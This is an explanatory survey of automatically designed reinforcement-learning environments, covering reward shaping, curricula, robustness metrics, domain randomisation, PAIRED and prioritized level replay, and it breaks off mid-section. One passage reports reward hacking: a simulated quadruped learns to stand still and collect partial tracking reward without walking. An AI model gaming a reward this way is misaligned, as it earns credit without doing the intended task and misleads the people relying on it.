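# Automatically designed reinforcement-learning environments: learned curricula, reward functions and state representations, and whether they make agents robust

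## What gets designed in a training environment, and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number after each action. A higher number means that things are going better, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the total over time. Nobody shows the agent the correct action. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way.

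An agent's abilities depend heavily on the environment it trains in. People have mostly designed these environments by hand, choosing the situations the agent meets, the behaviour that earns reward and the information the agent receives. A growing number of methods now make some of these choices automatically. Whether the resulting agents are robust, meaning that they still work when conditions change or get harder, is a separate question. Robustness also has several senses, and an agent can be robust in one but not another.

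### A robot learning to walk

A four-legged robot called ANYmal will serve as a running example. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained it to cross rough ground, slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles while following speed and heading commands. They used a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body moves and what it bumps into. Thousands of simulated robots practised in parallel on one graphics processor, and a controller for uneven ground took about twenty minutes to train.

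The state is the simulator's complete description of the robot and the ground under it at a given instant. The agent usually receives only part of the state, called the observation. ANYmal's observation consists of the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and velocities, the agent's own previous actions and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding terrain. The observation mapping is the function that turns the full state into the observation. It matters because a real robot can't sense everything that a simulator contains. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) worked with a small robot whose motion sensor does not directly measure how fast the body is travelling. The simulator provides the exact value, but on the real robot they needed a second neural network to estimate it.

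The action is whatever the agent outputs. For ANYmal, it is a desired position for each joint, which a simple controller converts into motor torque. The policy, here a neural network, turns observations into actions. After every step the agent gets a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from the starting pose to a fall or a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is at most 1. Training means searching for the policy with the highest expected return. The most common algorithm for this in robotics is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that experience, and a clipping rule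 removes the incentive for very large changes.

### What the engineer decides

According to *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024), which argues for automating environment design, most practitioners leave the PPO algorithm alone and adjust the environment until the robot behaves as intended. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022) defines a reinforcement-learning problem by its states, actions, transition rule, reward, starting states, terminal states and discount factor γ, all of which someone has to specify.

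The reward takes the most visible work to design. ANYmal's reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. For the small Solo12 robot, Aractingi and colleagues use one positive term, which shrinks exponentially as the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocity grows, and subtract penalties for faults such as slipping feet, a tilted body, jerky joints and wasted power. The engineer guesses the weights and then refines them, but improving one term can worsen another. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight on power from 0 to 4, power consumption fell from 17.7 to 10.2 watts, but the velocity error nearly doubled, from 0.079 to 0.145 metres per second. Training failed with weights above 10.

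Aractingi and colleagues found that an agent trained with this reward may learn to stand still. Under a command to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a motionless robot collects about 37% of the full tracking reward (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37) and avoids most of the penalties. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor that starts at zero and climbs slowly to one, so that the robot first learns to walk in any manner and later learns to avoid the penalties. Earning reward without accomplishing the intended task is called reward hacking, and the motionless robot is a mild case.

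The action space is also a design choice. Having the policy send torques straight to the motors takes the least engineering, but Aractingi and colleagues judge torque policies harder to transfer to a real robot. The policy can instead output target joint angles. A controller then pulls each joint toward its target like a spring with a damper, which keeps the motion stable even when the policy is poor.

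The designer also chooses the starting states and the rule for ending an episode. Starting the robot in a random pose works on flat ground, but on rough ground it tends to put the feet inside the terrain. Engineers therefore commonly start the robot on a small flat patch and let it walk off, which Park and colleagues give as an example of how task-specific this work gets. Solo12's episodes end when the body touches the ground. The real world never resets, but ending the episode there during training keeps the simulator from spending steps on a robot lying on its back.

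The last thing to design is the order of difficulty. A level is one concrete instance of an environment, such as a single patch of terrain, and a curriculum is a rule that decides which levels the agent trains on and when. Rudin and colleagues based their curriculum on video games. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch moves to a harder level, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves to an easier one. As the levels get harder, stair height increases from 5 to 20 centimetres and slope from 0 to 25 degrees. Robots that finish the hardest level go to a random one, which prevents them from forgetting how to walk on easier terrain. The rule runs automatically, but people chose the terrain types, the step heights and the promotion threshold.

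### Modelling a task and shaping it

Park and colleagues divide the work of designing an environment into modelling and shaping. Modelling means describing the task, which involves importing the robot and its surroundings into the simulator, placing them, and stating what counts as success. Shaping means altering that description so that a learning algorithm can make progress on the task. Suppose a robot must cross a field of rubble without falling, and its only reward is a 1 for arriving. An untrained policy falls almost at once in every episode, so every return is zero and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Rewarding the robot for matching a commanded speed, starting it on gentle ground, and ending the episode when it falls are all forms of shaping. The best-known form is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards.

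The distinction between modelling and shaping is not always clear. Varying the friction of the simulated floor could count as modelling, since real floors vary, or as shaping, if the engineer picks the range because it improves training. Defining success can be the hardest part of the design, but Park and colleagues mostly assume that someone has already defined the task.

Given a defined task, they write the whole process as an optimisation with two levels. They start from a handful of sample environments and split them into a reference set R, which the designer may look at, and a test set T, which the designer may not. A shaping function f turns the reference environments into the shaped environment f(R), where training happens. With J for expected return, the problem is then:

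choose f to maximise J(π\*, T), where π\* is a policy that maximises J(π, f(R)).

The inner level is ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer level is the search for the best f to train on. At present a person usually runs the outer level by training a policy, watching the robot, changing f and training again. Automating environment design means handing some of that loop to a program. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe automated reinforcement learning in general the same way, with an inner loop that trains and an outer loop that runs trials over anything left unspecified, from a single setting to an entire algorithm.

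Evaluating each candidate f requires a full training run, so an outer search that is reasonable at twenty minutes per run is impractical at several weeks. Park and colleagues note that some of the best methods for moving policies from simulator to robot do take weeks. PPO also finds a decent policy rather than the maximum used in the formula, so the outer level measures how well PPO does with a given f.

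The score has to come from T, without shaping, because f controls the reward. If the outer level used the shaped return, it would select a design that gives a huge reward at every step, whatever the agent does. Even when no design inflates its reward, returns under different reward functions are in different units. With a curriculum, a better policy gets promoted to harder ground and then earns less, so Rudin and colleagues had to switch theirs off before they could compare training set-ups by total reward. Scoring in the unshaped test environment removes these problems. A design that produces high returns during training but a robot that doesn't do the task gets a low score, and the outer level discards it.

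This needs a success metric, a measure of whether the agent really did the task, separate from the reward it trained on. Researchers have to design this metric too, and it has its own flaws. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, which compares curricula for walking robots, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) count an episode as a success if the robot never falls and finishes at least a set distance from where it started. But the commands include turns, so a robot that follows them can curve back toward its starting point. They calculate that one robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, would finish far enough away in only 62% of episodes even if it followed every command perfectly.

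### Four ways to measure robustness

Classically, a robust policy is the one with the highest worst-case return across a fixed set of ways the world might behave. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for methods that seek such policies, starts from this definition. Nobody can check a walking robot on every possible floor, so experimenters check a sample of floors, which they choose in different ways.

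The simplest measure is the mean success rate on random levels. Gilewicz and colleagues describe each terrain by eight numbers, such as slope, stair height and gap width, then draw 2,048 terrains at random and record how often the robot succeeds.

The robot can have a high average success rate and still fail every time on one kind of ground. Reporting mean success on the worst quarter of levels, or some other fraction, addresses this. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) proposed judging curricula by this measure, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. They draw 10,000 random solvable levels, run the policy ten times on each and keep the levels where that policy does worst. Then they run the policy again on those levels and report the new result. They exclude impossible levels because these would fill the bottom of the ranking for every policy.

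Without the second run, the number is badly wrong. If a policy succeeds half the time on every level and is tested for four episodes per level, one level in sixteen will show no successes by chance, and another four in sixteen will show just one. The "worst quarter" of levels will then have an average success rate of 0.19, the figure Gilewicz and colleagues give for this example, although all the levels are equally hard. Ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on a fresh set brings the average back to 0.5.

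Both of these measures draw their levels from the range that the curriculum could have used in training. Held-out levels are of a kind that the curriculum never trains on. For example, Gilewicz and colleagues test on seven families of regular terrain, including plain staircases, trenches and waves, whereas their training terrains mix all the features at random. The matching statistic is the generalisation gap, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes from supervised learning and describes as performance on the training levels minus performance on the test levels. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a policy is good, because a policy that fails everywhere has a gap of zero. Rutherford and colleagues object that held-out levels are arbitrary because people design them by hand, and that success on them need not represent performance in general.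 The objection is fair, but random draws from the training range can't show what happens outside it, so it is sensible to report results on both kinds of level.

The remaining measure keeps the task and changes the physics. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains a simulated hopping robot under standard conditions, then changes its torso mass and the friction coefficient. The paper takes its choice of parameters from earlier work to avoid selecting ones that favor its method. Chen and colleagues also disturb the observations, the actions, the timing of the control loop and the meaning of visual cues, in 273 configurations altogether. Methods built for robustness beat standard ones on average, but both groups got markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was meant to withstand did not reliably predict where it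 did well, so calling a method robust means little without specifying the change.

An invented example shows how far the measures can disagree. Two walking policies have these success rates:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels, mean | 80% | 75% |
| Random levels, worst quarter | 24% | 66% |
| Held-out levels, mean | 58% | 49% |
| Random levels with a heavier torso, mean | 41% | 63% |

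Policy A is close to perfect on three quarters of the random terrain and mostly falls on the rest. Policy B is mediocre nearly everywhere but rarely hopeless. A paper that reported only the top row would rank A first, but a search-and-rescue team whose robot carries a heavy pack would be right to choose B. Gilewicz and colleagues found such a disagreement on three of the five robots they tested, where the curriculum with the best result on random levels did not have the best result on held-out terrain.

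### Domain randomisation, the method to beat

Domain randomisation is a simple baseline for choosing training levels. It draws them at random from a fixed range, regardless of how the agent is doing. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied it to images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look to the network like just another variation.

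Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, did the same with physics. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. At the start of every episode they drew new values for 95 physical parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the damping of each joint and the friction of the puck. The training objective became the expected return averaged over those draws. The policy was not given the parameters, but it had a memory of its recent observations and actions, from which it could infer whether the puck was heavy or slippery and push accordingly. It did about as well on the real arm as in simulation, without any training on the real arm.

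People still decide how much to randomise. Rudin and colleagues sampled ANYmal's friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed the robot every ten seconds. For the lightweight Solo12, Aractingi and colleagues needed only to vary the joint controller's gains and add noise to the observations, whereas earlier work on other robots had also needed to vary masses and motor friction.

Plain randomisation optimises an average over levels, so a policy can score well while failing on part of the range. It also wastes computation because it always draws from the same distribution. Early in training, most levels may be too hard to teach the agent anything, and later many are too easy. More elaborate methods therefore use a teacher, a process that chooses or creates levels in response to the agent in training, called the student. When the teacher starts with only a space of possible levels, the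 method is called unsupervised environment design. Many such teachers look for levels with high regret, where the student's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. Teachers require extra computation and can fail in new ways, while random draws require almost no computation, so plain randomisation is the natural baseline for any teacher.

Methods that automate rewards or observations need the same sort of comparison, usually with a version an engineer wrote by hand. In every case, the questions are how the automation works step by step, whether the trained agents cope with changed or harder conditions and by which measure, and what people still designed by hand or what new problems arose.

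## PAIRED: an adversary that builds mazes

A teacher can adapt levels to a student only if some features of the environment can be changed. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) formally defined such an environment and trained a neural network to set those features, which in their main experiment were the walls of a maze. They called the method PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). Its theory is elegant and its first results were good, but it has proved hard to train.

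### Underspecified environments

An underspecified environment has everything that defines an ordinary one, plus a set Θ of free parameters. Picking a value θ from Θ produces one level. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compare an underspecified environment to a level editor in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*.

In the maze experiment, the teacher places the student, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks on a 15 by 15 grid with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 free tiles. The rules of movement and the reward for reaching the goal stay the same in every maze. Free parameters can also change within an episode. For a simulated robot, θ could be a sequence of pushes, one for each time step.

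A teacher is then a rule that takes the student's current policy and returns a distribution over Θ. Domain randomisation always returns the uniform distribution. In a maze, this is a weak curriculum because randomly placed blocks rarely form walls and corridors.

Minimax training, an obvious alternative, trains the teacher to make the student's return as low as possible. The teacher can do this perfectly by walling in the goal. The student then earns zero whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from, and the teacher can't improve its own score by building anything else. Dennis and colleagues point out that POET, an earlier system that generated terrain for a two-legged walker, needed a manually chosen reward threshold to filter out unsuitable levels and used a lot of computation on levels it then discarded.

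### Regret

Regret gets around the walled-in goal by comparing the student with what was possible. If U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, then:

Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ).

On an impossible level, no policy can achieve a higher return than the student, so the regret is zero. A minimax-regret policy has the smallest possible maximum regret over the levels in Θ.

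Suppose there are three levels and only two policies to choose from, so that the better of the two sets the best achievable return on each level:

| Level | Policy 1, return | Policy 2, return | Policy 1, regret | Policy 2, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both policies have a worst-case return of zero, because the impossible level is the worst case for each. Policy 2, which gives up a little return on the easy level but solves the hard one, has the lower maximum regret, 0.2 compared with 0.6 for policy 1.

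Maximising average return would also select policy 2 here, but it can lead to a bad choice in other cases. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five equally likely levels, where a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Each of those five averages 80, so maximising the average selects a policy that fails a level. That policy's maximum regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always scores 75.

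Decision theorists studied these rules before reinforcement learning existed, as ways to choose when the probabilities are unknown. Dennis and colleagues match domain randomisation to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the return-minimising teacher to Wald's maximin rule, and their own method to Savage's minimax regret.

They also prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, under two conditions. At least one policy must be able to succeed on all the solvable levels, and the reward gap C between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than both the spread among successes and the spread among failures. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level then has regret below C on every level, because it succeeds or fails exactly where the best policy for that level does. A policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least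 C there, so it can't minimize the maximum regret.

The condition on the reward is stricter than it looks, and the reward in the maze experiment doesn't satisfy it. A student that reaches the goal at step M out of a limit of T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. Rewards for success therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. In principle, a minimax-regret policy could fail the very longest mazes, where even a perfect run earns little and so a failure adds little regret.

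### Two students and an adversary

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, and finding that would take a separate training run for every maze. PAIRED estimates it from a second student. The protagonist is the student that the researchers want to keep. The antagonist has the same kind of network and the same view of the maze. The adversary is the teacher. All three start with random weights and train with PPO, repeating these steps:

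1. The adversary builds a level one object at a time. It places the student, then the goal, then a wall block on each of 50 further steps. Its input is the grid so far, the step number and a vector of random numbers, which allows it to build varied mazes. A block placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the finished level several times.
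3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Dennis and colleagues found that this was less noisy than a comparison of single episodes.
4. The adversary receives the estimate as its reward. The antagonist trains to increase it and the protagonist to decrease it.

The last step describes the theory, but in practice training the students on regret had mixed results. Neither student can see or influence the other's score, so regret is a noisy reward. When both students trained on the ordinary maze reward instead, they learned to solve more complex mazes. However, the settings that did best in tests on unfamiliar mazes trained both students on regret.

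If a maze is impossible, both students earn zero and so does the adversary. The adversary earns a reward only when the antagonist solves a maze that the protagonist doesn't, and the reward is larger for easier mazes. If the protagonist fails two mazes that the antagonist solves in 10% and 80% of the time limit, the formula above gives the antagonist 0.91 on the first and 0.28 on the second, so the first earns the adversary over three times as much. The adversary therefore does best by building the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, they stop producing regret and the adversary has to find harder ones, so the difficulty rises without anyone writing a schedule.

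### What holds at equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues prove that if PAIRED reaches one, and if the adversary and antagonist also jointly play their best response, the protagonist plays a minimax-regret policy.

The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player that picks both a level and a way of playing it. This combined player tries to maximize regret and the protagonist tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. When the combined player responds as well as possible, the antagonist plays optimally on the chosen level, and the estimated regret equals the true maximum regret. The minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games then implies that the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes maximum regret.

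The argument depends on the adversary and antagonist playing a joint best response. If neither student can solve any maze and the adversary builds only impossible ones, no player gains by changing alone. Neither student can learn to solve an impossible maze, and the adversary would create no regret by building a solvable maze that both students fail. This is a useless equilibrium. Requiring a joint best response rules it out, because the adversary and antagonist could switch together to a solvable maze and a policy that solves it.

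Without that requirement, Dennis and colleagues prove something weaker. The protagonist could always reduce regret to zero by copying the antagonist, so regret at equilibrium can't be positive. If any level had positive regret, the adversary would have chosen it. The protagonist therefore does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, but this guarantee is useful only if the antagonist performs well. The team also tried versions in which the best-performing student acted as the antagonist, so that the adversary couldn't cooperate with one fixed partner. These students solved less complex mazes and did worse on unfamiliar ones than students trained with a fixed antagonist, though still better than those trained by domain randomisation or by a return-minimising adversary.

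The guarantee depends on training reaching an equilibrium, on the adversary and antagonist coordinating, and on the minimax theorem applying to the game. Concluding that the protagonist solves every solvable level also requires the clear gap between success and failure. The guarantee covers only the levels in Θ, so it does not extend to a larger maze or a different kind of obstacle. The most doubtful assumption is that training reaches equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents against each other may not converge.

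Even a protagonist at equilibrium may have stopped learning too early, a problem that *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls regret stagnation. Suppose two mazes look identical at the first fork, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A policy made for either maze alone would turn the correct way, but a policy for both has to guess, so some regret remains however long it trains. If that regret is 0.3 and is the highest on any level, the adversary can keep proposing these two mazes indefinitely. The protagonist may have a regret of 0.29 on every other level and still count as a minimax-regret policy, even though it could have improved on all of them.

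### The original mazes and the hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, a return-minimising adversary, and a population of such adversaries and students, which was their closest approximation to POET. Under domain randomisation, the mazes stayed equally hard throughout training. The return-minimising adversaries were not rewarded for helping the student improve, and their students learned to solve mazes about as long as those solved by students trained with domain randomisation. PAIRED's mazes began with few blocks and short routes and steadily became more complex. Its protagonist learned to solve mazes with longer shortest paths than students trained with the other methods could.

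The students then faced held-out levels without further training. Levels that differed only in the number of blocks were easy for students of every method, although the return-minimising adversary's students did noticeably worse with 50 blocks. The hard tests were three human-designed layouts: sixteen connected rooms, a labyrinth and a maze. PAIRED's protagonists solved the labyrinth in 40% of trials and the maze in 18%. The return-minimising adversary's students solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and students trained with domain randomisation solved neither.

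These differences were striking in 2020, but each percentage comes from only fifty trials, ten for each of five training runs, and PAIRED still failed the maze more than four times out of five. The team also chose each method's settings partly by its performance on validation levels that included another labyrinth and another maze, so it tuned the methods on similar levels even though the students never trained on them. Training was also long. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that the original runs took 3 billion steps, twelve times the 250 million he used in his own maze comparison.

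The other experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra torques to the joints at every time step, so the free parameters changed within the episode. The limit on its strength rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to the full amount over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the return-minimising adversary made the task unsolvable, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary had to leave the antagonist able to hop, so the task remained feasible. When the team later changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED policy performed better. This experiment tests robustness to changed physics, whereas the mazes test robustness to held-out levels.

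### Why the adversary is hard to train

Mediratta and colleagues give three main reasons why PAIRED does worse in practice than its theory suggests. First, the adversary makes dozens of choices in building a maze before it gets any reward, and the reward doesn't indicate which of them mattered. Second, both students keep changing, so a maze that produced high regret earlier in training may produce none later. Third, there are many parameters to set. *TRACED* (2025), which proposes a different way to estimate regret, also cites the shifting levels and the size of the level space.

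The adversary often settles on a narrow set of designs before training ends, and the protagonist often falls permanently behind. Mediratta and colleagues show this in a car-racing simulator, where the adversary draws a track by setting twelve control points. Early on, it found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't, and the protagonist never recovered. After about 2 million steps the tracks became very simple, since even those produced regret. After 5 million, the protagonist still couldn't drive plain round tracks, which the antagonist found easy despite using the same algorithm and training on the same tracks. Jiang also reports overly simple tracks that happen to suit the antagonist. The gap between the two students is a poor estimate of regret here because it reflects accidental differences in their training histories.

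Mediratta and colleagues tried several repairs. They rewarded all three networks for varied behaviour, so that the adversary would keep exploring designs. They also had the protagonist imitate the antagonist, which by construction can already solve the level. In another version, random edits to existing levels replaced the neural adversary. With the right repair for each environment, they report, PAIRED matched or beat methods that replay and edit randomly generated levels. Several of these variants appear in the 2026 comparison on walking robots, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*

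Despite these repairs, trained level generators still tend to perform worse than replay, according to Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Some researchers now leave PAIRED out of their comparisons. *PACE* (2026) excludes it on the grounds that PAIRED's extra policies and environment steps make it too different computationally.

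One reason to still train an adversary is that random generation is less likely to find useful hard levels in larger mazes. In most random mazes with a locked door and a key, for example, the student can walk around the door, and only a few require the key. Mead and colleagues find that replay methods fail in larger environments for this reason. Their generator builds only the part of the maze that the student is about to see, while the student is walking through it. The generator then receives reward throughout the episode, and tiles that the student never sees don't add noise. They report that this generator, combined with a new regret estimate, matches or beats replay in small mazes and does substantially better in large ones.

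PAIRED's adversary also receives no direct information about what its student, the protagonist, can do. It sees the unfinished maze, and adapts to the protagonist only through gradual changes to its own weights. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a teacher that receives the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels and is rewarded for improving those scores evenly. The paper reports better results than PAIRED and other baselines when the number of training levels is limited. The teacher first has to practise on a succession of students, so the approach makes most sense for someone who plans to train many.

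### What the 2025 framework proves

Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that PAIRED is unlikely to reach the equilibrium its theorem needs. The original analysis treats the game as a finite table of payoffs, with the student choosing among deterministic policies, but the actual players are neural networks updated by small gradient steps. The objective is nonconvex in the student's weights and nonconcave in the adversary's, so both players can have many local optima. The minimax theorem doesn't apply to such a game, and there is little theory showing that gradient steps converge in it.

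Their method, called NCC, does away with the neural adversary. It starts from a fixed list of N levels, and the teacher is simply a list of probabilities y₁, …, y_N for drawing each one. If x stands for the student's weights and sᵢ(x) for its regret on level i, the problem is:

minimise over x the maximum over y of Σ yᵢsᵢ(x) + αH(y).

H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, and α is a positive weight. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all its probability on the level with the highest regret. The term makes the objective strongly concave in y, so the teacher has exactly one best set of probabilities for any given student, and gradient steps will find it. The teacher takes much larger steps than the student, so it stays close to its best response as the student slowly changes.

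Monette and colleagues prove that, if the teacher responds optimally, the algorithm finds a policy where the gradient of the student's objective is smaller than any chosen tolerance ε, so no small change to the weights would help much. Their upper bound on the number of iterations can grow sixteenfold when ε is halved. This result is the first convergence guarantee for unsupervised environment design, but it is much weaker than the property PAIRED has at equilibrium. The policy is only locally optimal and might fail many solvable levels. It is also the best policy visited during training, which may not be the last.

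The conditions are demanding:

- The number of levels and the length of episodes are finite, and rewards are bounded.
- The policy varies smoothly with its weights and gives every action some minimum probability. The teacher likewise gives every level some minimum probability.
- The teacher's score is regret or the negative of the student's return, so that the two sides have exactly opposed interests.
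- Both sides use plain stochastic gradient steps, with step sizes and batch sizes that the theorem prescribes.

Monette and colleagues relax most of this in their experiments because the strict version performed worse. They train with PPO and an adaptive optimiser, usually swap fresh random levels into the list, and often score levels by learnability, which is highest for levels the student solves half the time. The largest improvement over earlier methods came on XLand-Minigrid, a set of varied grid-world tasks. NCC did better there only when it scored levels by learnability, and the published settings put the entropy weight at zero, so the theorem doesn't cover that result. On ordinary mazes, where the best achievable return can be computed, the regret version was clearly the most robust method on the worst solvable levels. That is encouraging for regret as an objective, though the training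 on mazes also departed from the theory.

### What people still designed

PAIRED automates the choice of θ, but people still choose Θ, including the grid, the limit of 50 blocks and how the adversary places objects. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that went through the 169 tiles in order, placing the student, the goal, a block or nothing on each. Students trained with this adversary solved mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design they kept. They attribute this to an untrained adversary producing mostly impossible mazes when it works tile by tile. Both students then earn zero, so the adversary has no regret to learn from. They advise designers to check that a random adversary can build feasible levels.

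People also wrote the reward. Its bonus for speed gives the adversary the most reward for building the easiest unsolved maze, and the argument that difficulty will rise gradually depends on that bonus.

The student saw only a 5 by 5 window around itself and the direction it was facing, which probably explains part of its success on unfamiliar mazes. Dennis and colleagues note that the adversary's block arrangements look much like the inside of a real maze through such a small window, although nothing in the adversary's training specified what a maze was. If the student had seen the whole grid, the hand-designed labyrinth would have looked much less like its training environments.

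## Replaying and editing levels: Robust PLR, ACCEL and learnability

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build useful mazes, and it learns slowly. Random generation sometimes produces a useful maze without any learning, so a much simpler teacher can generate levels at random, keep the ones that seem to teach the student something and replay them later. Many of PAIRED's successors work this way. They all need a score for how useful a level is, and the usual scores have turned out to be poor.

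### A buffer, a score and a sampling rule

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the basic method, PLR. It only needs a simulator that can recreate a level from an identifier, such as a random seed, and needs no control over the level generator. Before each episode, PLR decides at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. The student trains on the level either way, and PLR then scores the level and records when the student played it.

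PLR scores a level using the errors in the student's own predictions. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value function V, which predicts the return the student will collect from its current situation onward. After each step, the temporal-difference error δ = r + γV(next) − V(current) measures how far the outcome departed from the prediction. For every step of the episode, PLR adds up the errors from that step onward, giving later ones less weight, and takes the absolute value of the sum. The level's score is the average of these values over all steps. The errors should be small on levels that are hopeless or already mastered, because the student correctly predicts the result, and largest on levels at the edge of its ability, where the results vary.

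PLR then ranks the levels by score and replays level i with probability:

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Here c is the number of episodes so far, and Cᵢ is the value of c when the student last played level i. The temperature β controls how strongly the rule favours the top ranks, and ρ is the weight on staleness. In an invented buffer of four levels, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the rule gives these probabilities:

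| Level | Score | Episodes since last played | Share by rank | Share by staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 10 | 48% | 5% | 35% |
| B | 0.20 | 20 | 24% | 10% | 20% |
| C | 0.10 | 30 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| D | 0.05 | 140 | 12% | 70% | 29% |

Level D has the lowest score but the second-highest chance of replay, because its score is 140 episodes old and the student has changed since then. Only the order of the scores matters, so level A would have the same chance with a score of 5. Sampling in proportion to the raw scores, or always replaying the highest-scoring level, tended to work less well.

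Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on Procgen, a set of sixteen video games with procedurally generated levels. The students trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen levels from the same generator, so this tested generalisation to new levels under the same rules. PLR significantly improved their results on ten games. Combined with an existing method that alters the images the student sees, it raised test returns to more than 76% above the standard baseline.

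### Training on less data

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gave PLR its first theoretical basis by describing it as a game with two teachers. One teacher replays the levels with the highest regret, and the other generates random levels. The student trains on the first teacher's levels with probability p and on the second's with probability 1 − p. The student's best response is a compromise that can give up some robustness for better results on ordinary random levels.

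Under this compromise, if returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the student's worst-case regret at a Nash equilibrium is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the lowest achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and an even split between the teachers (p = 0.5), that margin is 1, the largest regret possible, so the bound is no guarantee. At p = 0.95, it is 0.1.

The margin comes entirely from training on random levels, and the robust variant of PLR removes it by not training on them. The student still plays each new random level so that the algorithm can score it, but the algorithm updates the policy only on replayed levels. If training reaches an equilibrium and the score is the true regret, the student then has a minimax-regret policy, as in PAIRED.

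Jiang and colleagues report that the robust variant, even though it throws away data, beat both the original PLR and PAIRED on human-designed mazes and Formula 1 tracks that the students had never seen. Random tracks in their car-racing simulator have few sharp turns. The tracks that robust PLR kept were harder and looked more like real circuits.

Collecting the discarded experience still takes computation. In a robot navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that training took 42 minutes with ordinary PLR and 84 minutes with the robust variant, which used twice as many environment steps.

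### Stand-ins for regret

True regret can't be computed in practice because that would require an optimal policy for each of the thousands of levels in a buffer. Replay methods approximate it from quantities that the training run already produces, instead of using a second student as PAIRED does. Two approximations are common.

Positive value loss is PLR's original score, except that it counts only steps where the student does better than its value function predicted. If Aₜ is the discounted sum of errors from step t onward, the score is (1/T) Σₜ max(Aₜ, 0). When the value function predicts a return of 0.3 and the student gets 0.8, that step adds about 0.5 to the sum. When the two numbers are swapped, it adds nothing. The score treats an unexpectedly good result as a sign that the student can still improve. But it depends on the returns of the current policy, which may be far from optimal.

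Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the value prediction V(oₜ) with R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on the level. The score is (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)), where oₜ is the observation at step t. One success early in training keeps R_max high, even if the current policy always fails.

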